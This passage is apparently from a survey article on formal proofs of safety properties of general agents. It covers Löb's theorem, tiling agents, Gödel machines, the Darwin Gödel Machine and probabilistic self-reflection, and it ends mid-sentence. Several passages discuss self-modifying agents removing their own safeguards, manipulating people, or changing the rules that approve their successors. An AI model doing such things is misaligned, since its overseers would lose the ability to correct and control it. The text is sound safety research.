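# Formal proofs of safety-relevant properties of general agents

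## What it would mean to prove something about every agent of a kind

A formal proof about general agents is a mathematical argument that every artificial agent of a certain kind has some property that matters for safety. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. A successful proof would hold regardless of what code the agent runs or how its developers trained it. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California formerly called the Singularity Institute. The field now includes results from logic, decision theory, machine learning and the theory of computation, and their assumptions vary a good deal.

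### Agents, policies and safety properties

In this literature, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever produces the observations and reacts to the actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses O for the set of possible observations and A for the set of actions. It describes the agent by its policy, a function π that assigns to each observation o an action π(o) = a available at o. Anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation, so a policy can depend on the past. This description leaves out source code and training history, so a neural network and a hand-written table have the same policy if they pick the same action after every observation.

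For example, a small delivery cart runs along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with a charger on square 0 and an open stairwell just past square 3. The cart observes the number of its square and whether a red stop lamp is lit, so there are eight possible observations. Its three actions are left, right and wait. "Left" on square 0 leaves it where it is, and "right" on square 3 sends it down the stairs. A person may switch the lamp on or off at any time. A policy for this cart is a table that lists one action for each observation, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible policies.

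A safety property is a condition on what the agent does in its environment. For example, the cart must never go down the stairs, and it must wait whenever the lamp is lit. A specification is a formal statement of such a property, exact enough to prove or refute.

### Three claims that sound alike

An engineer's proof that the cart is safe could be a proof about one program. The engineer takes the code that the cart runs, writes a specification, and proves that the code meets it. This is the most mature branch of the subject, and chip designers verify processors this way. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* names several recent collections of tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Most of them pair a single small function with a specification written in advance. The paper takes up the harder question of whether the method extends to production code spread over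 many files. A proof of this sort lapses when the code changes, so the engineer has to start again if the cart's network is trained further.

The announcement could also concern an ideal agent, which is defined mathematically and has no limit on computation. An ideal cart might go through every possible future of the corridor and pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is often possible to prove clean theorems about such an agent because its definition fixes what it does, but nobody can build it. Any real cart is a bounded agent, with limited computing time and memory. A theorem about the ideal cart applies to the real one only if somebody also shows that the approximation keeps the property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended starting with the unbounded case when he announced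 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a draft on his research with a colleague, Herreshoff. He argued that a recipe for perfect chess that needs infinite computing power is very far from Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, but that someone who cannot give even that recipe is too confused about chess to have any hope of building a bounded player. He granted that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for AI systems that modify themselves.

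The engineer may instead have proved something about every agent that meets a stated condition, whatever its code or training. The phrase "proofs about general agents" most naturally suggests this kind of implementation-independent theorem. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with bounded regret across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate world model. Regret is the amount by which an agent's performance falls short of the best possible, and a world model is a predictor of how the environment responds to actions. Because the condition concerns only performance, the theorem also applies to agents trained without an explicit model.

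In this report's title, "general" describes the agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses "generalist" for agents that can perceive, reason and act effectively across diverse environments and tasks. A theorem's generality depends instead on how many agents satisfy its condition. For example, a theorem about all carts in one corridor covers many very narrow agents, while a proof about one household robot covers a single general agent.

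### How much the condition lets in

An implementation-independent theorem has the form ∀π (C(π) → S(π)), which means that every policy π that meets condition C has safety property S. In the cart example, we can count the policies that each choice of C excludes.

Without any condition, the claim that every cart avoids the stairs is false, because one of the 6,561 tables has "right" in all eight rows. But we can prove it for the case where the lamp stays off if we add a condition about skill, which is that the cart then reaches the charger from every starting square. On square 3, such a cart can't have the action "wait", because a fixed table gives the same action every time and the cart would stay there forever. It can't have "right" either, because it would fall, so its action must be "left". On square 2, "wait" fails for the same reason, and "right" would send the cart back and forth between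 squares 2 and 3 forever, so the action must again be "left". The same reasoning applies to square 1. On square 0 the cart may do anything, since a step to the right only takes it to square 1, from which it comes straight back. So we can conclude, without looking inside the cart, that every cart that reaches the charger from every square with the lamp off also stays off the stairs with the lamp off.

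The theorem covers 243 of the 6,561 policies, because there are three options on square 0 with the lamp off and 81 ways of filling the four rows for a lit lamp. It doesn't constrain what the cart does when the lamp is lit, and some of the 243 policies send the cart toward the stairs as soon as the lamp comes on. Adding a second condition, that the cart waits whenever the lamp is lit, makes the conclusion hold at all times, but the theorem then covers only three policies.

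Some assumptions are easier to miss. The argument relied on a table whose only inputs are the square and the lamp. If the cart also has a counter, so that its observation includes the number of trips it has made, the theorem fails, because the cart can return to its charger nine times and take the stairs on the tenth. The argument also depended on the wheels never slipping. That assumption restricts the environments rather than the agents, but a cart on a wet floor still falls outside the theorem. Dropping an assumption makes the theorem more general, provided the conclusion still holds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem about world models in this way, to cases where the agent sees only part of its environment and where chance plays a role.

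Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent would ever prefer to modify itself. They first assume fairness, meaning that the agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it works inside. An environment that punished programs for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair, and an unfair environment could also punish agents for staying as they are. Assuming only fairness, they prove that an agent that selects its entire policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they do not think it would be feasible to build a powerful agent that works this way. For an agent that selects its actions one at a time, they need a further assumption, roughly that whenever some overall policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action from that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. They call this theorem "still not very satisfying", because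 the agent's trust in itself follows almost directly from the added assumption.

A true theorem can be of little use because, as here, its condition nearly restates its conclusion. It can also have a condition that no agent meets, in which case it holds trivially and applies to nothing. Even with a good theorem, someone still has to find out whether a given agent meets the condition. For the cart, that takes four trial runs, one from each square, plus confidence that there is no hidden counter.

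### Why some researchers wanted proofs

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tried. The cart with the counter passes any test of nine trips or fewer, and an agent in the open world will sooner or later meet situations that no tester thought of. The founders of MIRI's programme had a more specific worry, that an agent that rewrites its own program will soon no longer be the program that anyone tested. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this worry to I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements and far surpass human intelligence.

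In the 2013 announcement, Yudkowsky explained that statistical testing seemed the wrong tool for this because risk accumulates over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of coming through a thousand rewrites intact, and about one chance in 22,000 of coming through ten thousand. A good average score on test problems does not remove the risk at each step. With proofs, whatever follows from true axioms is also true, so if the axioms are true, the ten-thousandth proof adds no new risk. Yudkowsky limited the argument to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, partly because a computer chip is a far more predictable environment than the world outside it.

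The model for such proofs was hardware verification. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed to engineers who must get a chip with 155 million transistors right before it ships because they cannot patch it afterwards. People guide the proof that the design is correct, and a machine verifies every step. An AI that could do both might keep its goals stable through a great many changes to its own code.

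None of this promised certainty, although readers often thought it did. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) draws a comparison with cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers, and the scheme became known as "provably secure". But its security still depended on the assumption that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest also soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which the specification had not covered. MIRI concluded that, for AI, "If we prove it correct, it might work." It added that without a proof the system definitely would not work, but this is a much stronger claim, and the cryptographic examples do not support it. MIRI also suggested that Yudkowsky had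 probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than about its behaviour in the physical world.

Proof also attracted these researchers because an agent has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor, from the successor's known properties. It cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, or it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whose report is summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on formal proofs alone, but they considered proof the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

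Later work still addresses self-modification but is less closely tied to logic. Demski and colleagues argue that developers need to give an AI system a good property at the outset and also be assured that the system will have no motive to remove its safeguards, either by editing itself or by manipulating people. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* revives the older idea for programming languages, with a rule that a program may change itself only if the change carries a proof. There is disagreement over whether theories that set aside architecture and training data can reveal much about real systems, as the replies to Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) show.

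### Formal theories and what they can prove about themselves

A proof in the strict sense belongs to a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. It is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives as the central requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A computer can therefore check a proof without understanding it.

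The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number x to the next, written x′. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

A theory about numbers can also serve as a theory about proofs and programs, because numbers can stand for strings of symbols. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Gödel Numbering*, works through one such code. It assigns 1 to the symbol 0, 2 to the successor mark ′, and 5 to the equals sign, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as powers of the first three primes and multiplying gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Since every number has only one factorisation into primes, the sequence can be recovered from the number. For example,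 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, PA's name for the number one. Program code is also a string of symbols, so the same method turns "this program never outputs 'right' on square 3" into a sentence of arithmetic.

Whole proofs have code numbers too. Let Prf(x, y) be the arithmetical formula for "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y". A computer can settle any instance of it by decoding x and checking the steps. The provability predicate Prov(y) is short for ∃x Prf(x, y), which says that some proof exists. Logicians write □A for the sentence within PA that expresses "PA proves A". A computer that searches through all proofs in order will eventually find a proof of A if there is one, but if there is none the search may run for ever. So whenever PA proves A it also proves □A, but it does not in general prove ¬□A when A has no proof.

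A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. The encyclopedia's entry *Provability Logic* takes PA to be sound, meaning that every sentence PA proves is true of the natural numbers. Within PA, soundness is expressed by the sentences □A → A, one for each sentence A. Consistency is a weaker property. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so PA can express its own consistency as ¬□(0 = 1).

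Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that a consistent formal theory containing enough elementary arithmetic cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. Mathematicians can prove PA's consistency in a stronger theory, such as set theory, but the same limit applies to that theory's proof of its own consistency.

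PA proves that 0 and 1 are different, so within PA the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which PA cannot prove. PA therefore cannot prove this instance of its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove an instance □A → A only when it already proves A.

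## Löb's theorem and the agent that must prove its successor safe

An agent that acts on proofs needs the sentence □A → A to rely on another agent's proof of A. Löb's theorem rules out most of these sentences. For any consistent formal theory T that contains PA, if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T also proves φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that Martin Hugo Löb found the theorem in the 1950s while answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Since T then proves □H → H, it also proves H by Löb's theorem.

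### The proof

The proof uses three facts about provability in T.

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check any particular proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

It also uses a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), so L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Gödel numbering makes this self-reference possible. A formula can describe how to build a code number, and a logician can choose the construction so that it yields the code of that same formula.

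Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first fact applied to line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second fact again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
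9. □L, by the first fact applied to line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for any φ, true or false, so a theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence and be inconsistent.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft describes agents that have a goal G, written as a logical statement, and take an action only after proving that it achieves G. For the delivery cart, G might be that the parcels arrive and no cart ever goes down the stairs. The available actions include building another agent. The draft calls an agent that approves the construction of agents much like itself "tiling", after the repeating pattern that results.

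Let the parent A₁ and its proposed successor A₂ both reason in T. Write S(x) for the sentence "if A₂ takes action x, then G is achieved". The successor's code lets it take x only after it has found a proof of S(x) in T. To build A₂, the parent needs a proof that building it achieves G, and the natural argument runs as follows:

1. If A₁ builds A₂, then A₂ takes some action x.
2. A₂ takes x only if it has a proof of S(x), so □S(x).
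3. □S(x) → S(x).
4. Therefore S(x).
5. A₂ takes x, so by line 4 the goal is achieved.

A₁ can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading A₂'s code, and lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic. The problem is line 3, the schema "what is provable is true". A₁ doesn't know which action A₂ will choose, so it needs line 3 for every x that A₂ might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 only for those x for which it already proves S(x). Driving right from square 3 ruins the goal, so if x is that action, a proof of S(x) would have to show that A₂ never takes it. A₁ would have to work through A₂'s decisions in advance, which it cannot do for a smarter successor.

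This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when A₂ is an exact copy of A₁. A person who believes that T is sound can see that A₂ is as safe as A₁, but A₁ cannot prove it.

The difficulty arises even when the successor cannot act freely. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant only to prove theorems. The machine may act only if A holds, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. From this the machine can conclude that A is provable (□A), but not A itself, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is astronomically long.

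Letting □A license whatever A licenses is an obvious repair that handles the assistant, but Weaver gives two cases that it misses. The machine may prove "A or □A" without proving either half. It may also prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, without being able to prove "for all n, A(n)". No consistent theory T that contains PA can always make this last inference. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T proves that each instance is provable, since either n is not the code of such a proof, which a computation confirms, or it is, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "for all n, A(n)" means that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

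A more ambitious but dangerous repair makes the rule refer to itself. Suppose an agent may take x whenever it proves ψ(x), where ψ(x) means "x is safe, or ψ(x) is provable". The rule is meant to make every chain of provability claims end in a proof of safety, but it actually permits every action, including unsafe ones such as driving down the stairs. This is because T proves □ψ(x) → ψ(x) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ(x) for every x.

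### Why not demand a proof for each modification?

Some critics with a background in program verification have replied that the agent could require a safety proof for every proposed modification. Some safe modifications would have no proof, but the agent can do without them.

The 2013 work starts from this proposal. A₁ already requires a proof for each modification, and the obstacle concerns what that proof must contain when the modified agent will go on to make its own modifications. This problem differs from undecidability, which would matter little if a test could settle the useful programs but not every program. Here the agent cannot prove that even a copy of itself is safe.

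A stronger version of the critics' objection is that an agent can choose successors that are easy to analyse. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, list every possible transition between them, and check the resulting finite diagram by brute force. Engineers verify quite complex software this way, and such a proof contains no statement about the soundness of T. Replacing a slow sorting routine with a fast one doesn't require such a statement either, since A₁ can prove that both give the same output.

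Defenders of the research answered that these methods work by following what a particular piece of code does. They had in mind a chain of a million agents, each building the next, in which neither the programmers nor the first agent could understand the last agent's design. The only available argument for the last agent's safety is then that the agent before it builds only safe agents, and that argument needs line 3. This seems right about such a chain. But when critics asked for a concrete system that runs into the obstacle, the defenders could offer only toy models, on the grounds that nobody could yet write down a general AI of any kind. The theorem shows that one natural design fails, but not that a practical self-modifying system must use it.

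### Weaker successors, and theories that never run out

The parent can always approve a successor whose theory is weaker. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), let T₁ be PA together with the statement that T₀ is sound, and so on, with each theory proving the soundness of the one below. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. After a hundred generations, the successor reasons in PA and can't approve a successor as strong as itself. The chain still ends if it starts from an infinitely high level, because any descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting past the finite) has finitely many steps.

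Later agents can also prove less mathematics than earlier ones. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player eventually wins however they choose their cuts. T₁ can prove this for hydras of all heights at once, but PA can prove it only for each height separately.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each at least as strong as T and each able to prove the next one sound. The simplest attempt gives every Uₙ axioms stating that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. This fails because the theories are all defined the same way, so U₀ can prove that raising every index in one of its own proofs by one gives a proof in U₁. This lets U₀ prove that U₁ proves everything U₀ does, and the axioms about U₁ then imply that everything U₀ proves is true. U₀ therefore proves its own soundness, so by Löb's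 theorem it is inconsistent.

Their solution adds a condition to the axioms. Uₙ may rely on Uₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. A computation can confirm this condition for any particular n. But no Uₙ can prove that it holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent, so the trick of raising the index numbers no longer works. Each agent can now approve the next one forever, but U₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe is false. It does so by proving that a contradiction would follow if the condition always held, and therefore that the condition fails for some n. An agent offered a reward for finding a contradiction in ZF would have a proof that a long enough search must succeed, and would presumably search forever.

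Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids this false theorem. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the extended theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. The agents' criterion is now that an action must be safe for the next κ steps. When A₂ has proved that its action is safe for κ steps, A₁ may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step in which A₁ builds A₂ gives the κ steps that A₁'s own criterion requires.

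Induction on κ shows that this theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition is false. If the whole theory holds when κ is n, then everything it proves is true when κ is n, so the new axioms hold when κ is n + 1. The theory therefore holds for every value of κ. Reasoning from outside the theory, we can take κ to be as large as we like and conclude that the agents are safe for that many steps. But an agent reasoning within the theory cannot prove even that κ is greater than 0, so all of its trust in its successor is conditional on something it can't establish. It is also unclear what an agent that "believed" this theory would believe about κ.

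Weaver calls the two constructions clever but "nonstandard", and suspects that any solution to the problem as posed will be too. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* acknowledges in its abstract that avoiding the obstacle by technical means only partly addresses the underlying puzzles about rational coherence.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust between agents is also a problem. In one example, an endless line of agents, one for each moment in time, all have the goal of getting a button pressed at some point. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. If each agent fully trusts the next, the first reasons that the second will either press the button or hold back because it has proved that a later agent will press it. Trusting that proof, the first agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every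 later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. All of them have proved something false, so a theory that permits this reasoning is unsound.

A commenter in the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that the agents' argument is an induction with no base case. If the succession has to end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, some agent will press the button. The objection is correct, but the chain from T₁₀₀ down to PA also has a countdown, which the other constructions were meant to remove. An agent that cares when the button is pressed is in a better position, because it loses something with each delay.

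A satisfactory construction must allow enough trust to overcome the Löbian obstacle, but not so much that the agents put things off forever. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems in this area, reports that parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, a modified version of the guarded sequence, both meet these two requirements. It adds that researchers are still dissatisfied with these solutions but have not clearly specified what more they want. One remaining concern is Weaver's case of the assistant, in which an agent should be able to learn from reasoning done elsewhere in the world.

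Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented some of this in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), one of three MIRI papers covered by Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic. Because Löb's theorem still applies, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, a set so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. This assumption let them construct a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4 and show that whatever the logic proves is true. The theory in which they showed this is therefore stronger than the theory it is about, as in the descending chain. For a version of the polymorphic construction, which covers systems that replace themselves, they had to assume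 an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work shows that a machine can carry out this kind of reasoning in full detail, but the software only proves theorems and does not choose actions in an environment.

### Changing the logic

Weaver's own proposal adds to T a predicate for "A is assertible", written here as J(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system. One axiom scheme allows the step from A to J(A), but nothing allows the reverse step. The logic also omits the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) for sentences that contain J. A sentence that asserts its own non-assertibility is harmless under these two restrictions, but would cause trouble if either were lifted.

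The extended system proves that all its theorems, and even its own consistency, are assertible. If the original theory is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that J(A) licenses any action that A licenses. This rule handles the cases that defeated the simpler repair. From "A or □A" the machine gets "J(A) or J(A)", which is equivalent to J(A). If every instance A(n) is provable, every instance is assertible, and an axiom gives J("for all n, A(n)").

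The drawback is that the machine never proves A, because the programmer has decided that assertible is good enough. Delegating to a successor that acts also requires an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. Agent number i may act once it has proved that its action makes G assertible κᵢ times over (that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The parent adds one layer to whatever the successor proves, and κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so the parent's criterion is met. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but they can match any finite part of the list, which is enough to make the system consistent. Weaver also mentions the simpler option of letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, that could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

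Ahrenbach asks which assumption in the proof of Löb's theorem an agent could give up. He works with logics of knowledge and belief, where □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The third fact then becomes positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. Standard logics of knowledge include this principle and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Once the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Ahrenbach offers two logics that drop positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes A only if it considers it possible that it knows A.

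The repair works for belief but, I think, not for knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that what the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Some sentence M is equivalent to "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true, so the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know M, which proves M. By the rule, the agent then knows M, which is a contradiction. This argument goes back to the logician Richard Montague and doesn't use positive introspection. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA also can't drop introspection, because the third fact about provability is itself a theorem.

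In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes abandoning infinite sets. He argues that an agent can reason about its actions in a theory with a finite domain, because physics appears to limit the universe to about 10¹²⁴ bits of information. If the domain is {0, 1, 2}, for example, "for all x, A(x)" means A(0) and A(1) and A(2). Any statement in such a theory therefore reduces to a finite calculation, and the theory is consistent and complete. It also cannot express the sentence about all proofs on which Gödel's second theorem depends.

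Hibbard's argument is logically correct, but the calculation may involve 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ cases, which nobody can carry out. He accepts that a real agent would have to look for short proofs instead and would often fail to find one. The parent still needs some general reason to rely on what its successor will prove, and in a finite theory it may be unable to state that reason, let alone prove it. Limiting proof length doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either, because a version of it holds for bounded proofs. Some programs can use that version to cooperate with each other. Other researchers have tried replacing proof with probability.

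### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-modifying agent based on proof ten years before the tiling draft. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *2006* (2007), a later survey of AI's history, explains that the program's initial software contains axioms describing the hardware, the software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function chosen by the user. One part of the program deals with the environment while another systematically generates pairs of a proof and a program, until it finds a proof that switching to the new program will increase expected utility.

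Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is globally optimal, because the proof must compare switching now with continuing to search, which might find something better later. Relative to its axioms, then, the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. It can also replace its own proof searcher.

The theorem does not establish how often the machine will find a proof, and the machine may run forever on its original code. The Löbian obstacle is one reason to expect that it will find no proof for the most interesting rewrites. A faster sorting routine does not raise the obstacle, but if the new program will make its own future decisions by proof, the machine may need to know that those proofs are sound. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That holds only for humans who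 also insist on proof from the same axioms, and people often improve programs by trial and error instead.

Hibbard has another objection, which applies to both Gödel machines and tiling agents. A proof about the environment must assume how likely various observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. Those probabilities are somewhat arbitrary, so he concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

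Hibbard is right that a proof cannot be more certain than its premises. But the case for proofs was about how errors build up over many rewrites, and here proofs and statistical tests can differ. If there is a 1 percent chance that some assumption about the environment is false, the chance of trouble from that source stays at 1 percent even over a thousand proofs, because they all rely on the same assumption. Separate statistical tests can each let a bad rewrite through, so their risks add up. Hibbard's example of memory is harder to answer, because a fault can occur during any of the thousand rewrites, and that risk grows with their number no matter how good the proofs are.

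### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent that uses one language model but confuse an agent that uses another. Their system instead tests changes on programming benchmarks.

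It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small amount of Python code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code, but it doesn't change the language model. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has dropped.

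After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems in Python, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new features included more precise file editing and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, and both did worse than the full one. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements never fed back into the process, and progress soon tapered off. The second kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, so one bad change made later progress harder.

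The gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the run, the original agent scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

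These results are good evidence that a system can substantially improve its own code without proving anything, but much weaker evidence about safety. Chance alone can easily shift an agent's score on 60 tasks by six percentage points, so the tests can confirm a gain of 30 points over a whole run but often can't show whether a single change helped. A benchmark also measures only what its designers put into it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the process could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour, but they ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits and kept a record of all changes for people to review.

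They also put the archive and the rule for choosing parents out of the agents' reach. Later systems changed this outer process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal, guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in another successor, Hyperagents, the procedure that makes the modifications can itself be modified. The system can therefore change the rules by which it approves its successors, as in the situation the tiling agents were meant to model, but no proof is required.

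## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

The tiling agents of 2013 acted only on proof. Most real agents act on what they consider likely, and Löb's theorem does not hold for them. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation, which he published in April 2013.

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would replace "φ is provable" with "P(φ) is at least 0.9", where P(φ) is the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. It would say that an agent that can prove "if P(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ" can also prove φ. The false sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The agent can prove that 0 and 1 differ, so it knows that it gives this fact a probability near 1. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because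 it can refute the condition. But a consistent agent cannot prove 0 = 1. The same argument does not work for provability in Peano arithmetic (PA), because PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from □A to □□A, because an agent may give A a probability of at least 0.9 and still be certain only that this probability is at least 0.8999. The self-referential sentence L then has to mean "if P(L) is at least 0.8999, then φ", but the argument establishes only "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then φ", and the proof cannot close the gap between the two thresholds, however small it is.

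This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that any agent would leave itself unchanged. It also has a drawback. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that some methods by which programs can cooperate depend on Löb's theorem and don't carry over directly to probabilities.

### A theory that contains its own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way to assign probabilities that allows this slightly imprecise self-knowledge. Alfred Tarski had shown, in a theorem published in 1936, that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds for exactly the true sentences, because the language could then state "this sentence is not true". Christiano and colleagues showed that such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, a result that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic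 reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" starts with a theory T, adds a symbol P that T's axioms do not mention, and looks for a coherent way to assign probabilities to all the sentences of the enlarged language. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains coherence in terms of models, which are the possible worlds that a theory might describe. An assignment is coherent if the models can be weighted so that the probability of each sentence φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

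The symbol P should also describe the assignment itself. No assignment can meet the obvious requirement, which is that φ has a probability strictly between a and b if and only if the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If G has a probability below 1, then by the requirement "P(G) is less than 1" has probability 1, and so does G, which is a contradiction. If G has probability 1, then so does "P(G) is less than 1", and by the requirement G has a probability below 1, which is also a contradiction.

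Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

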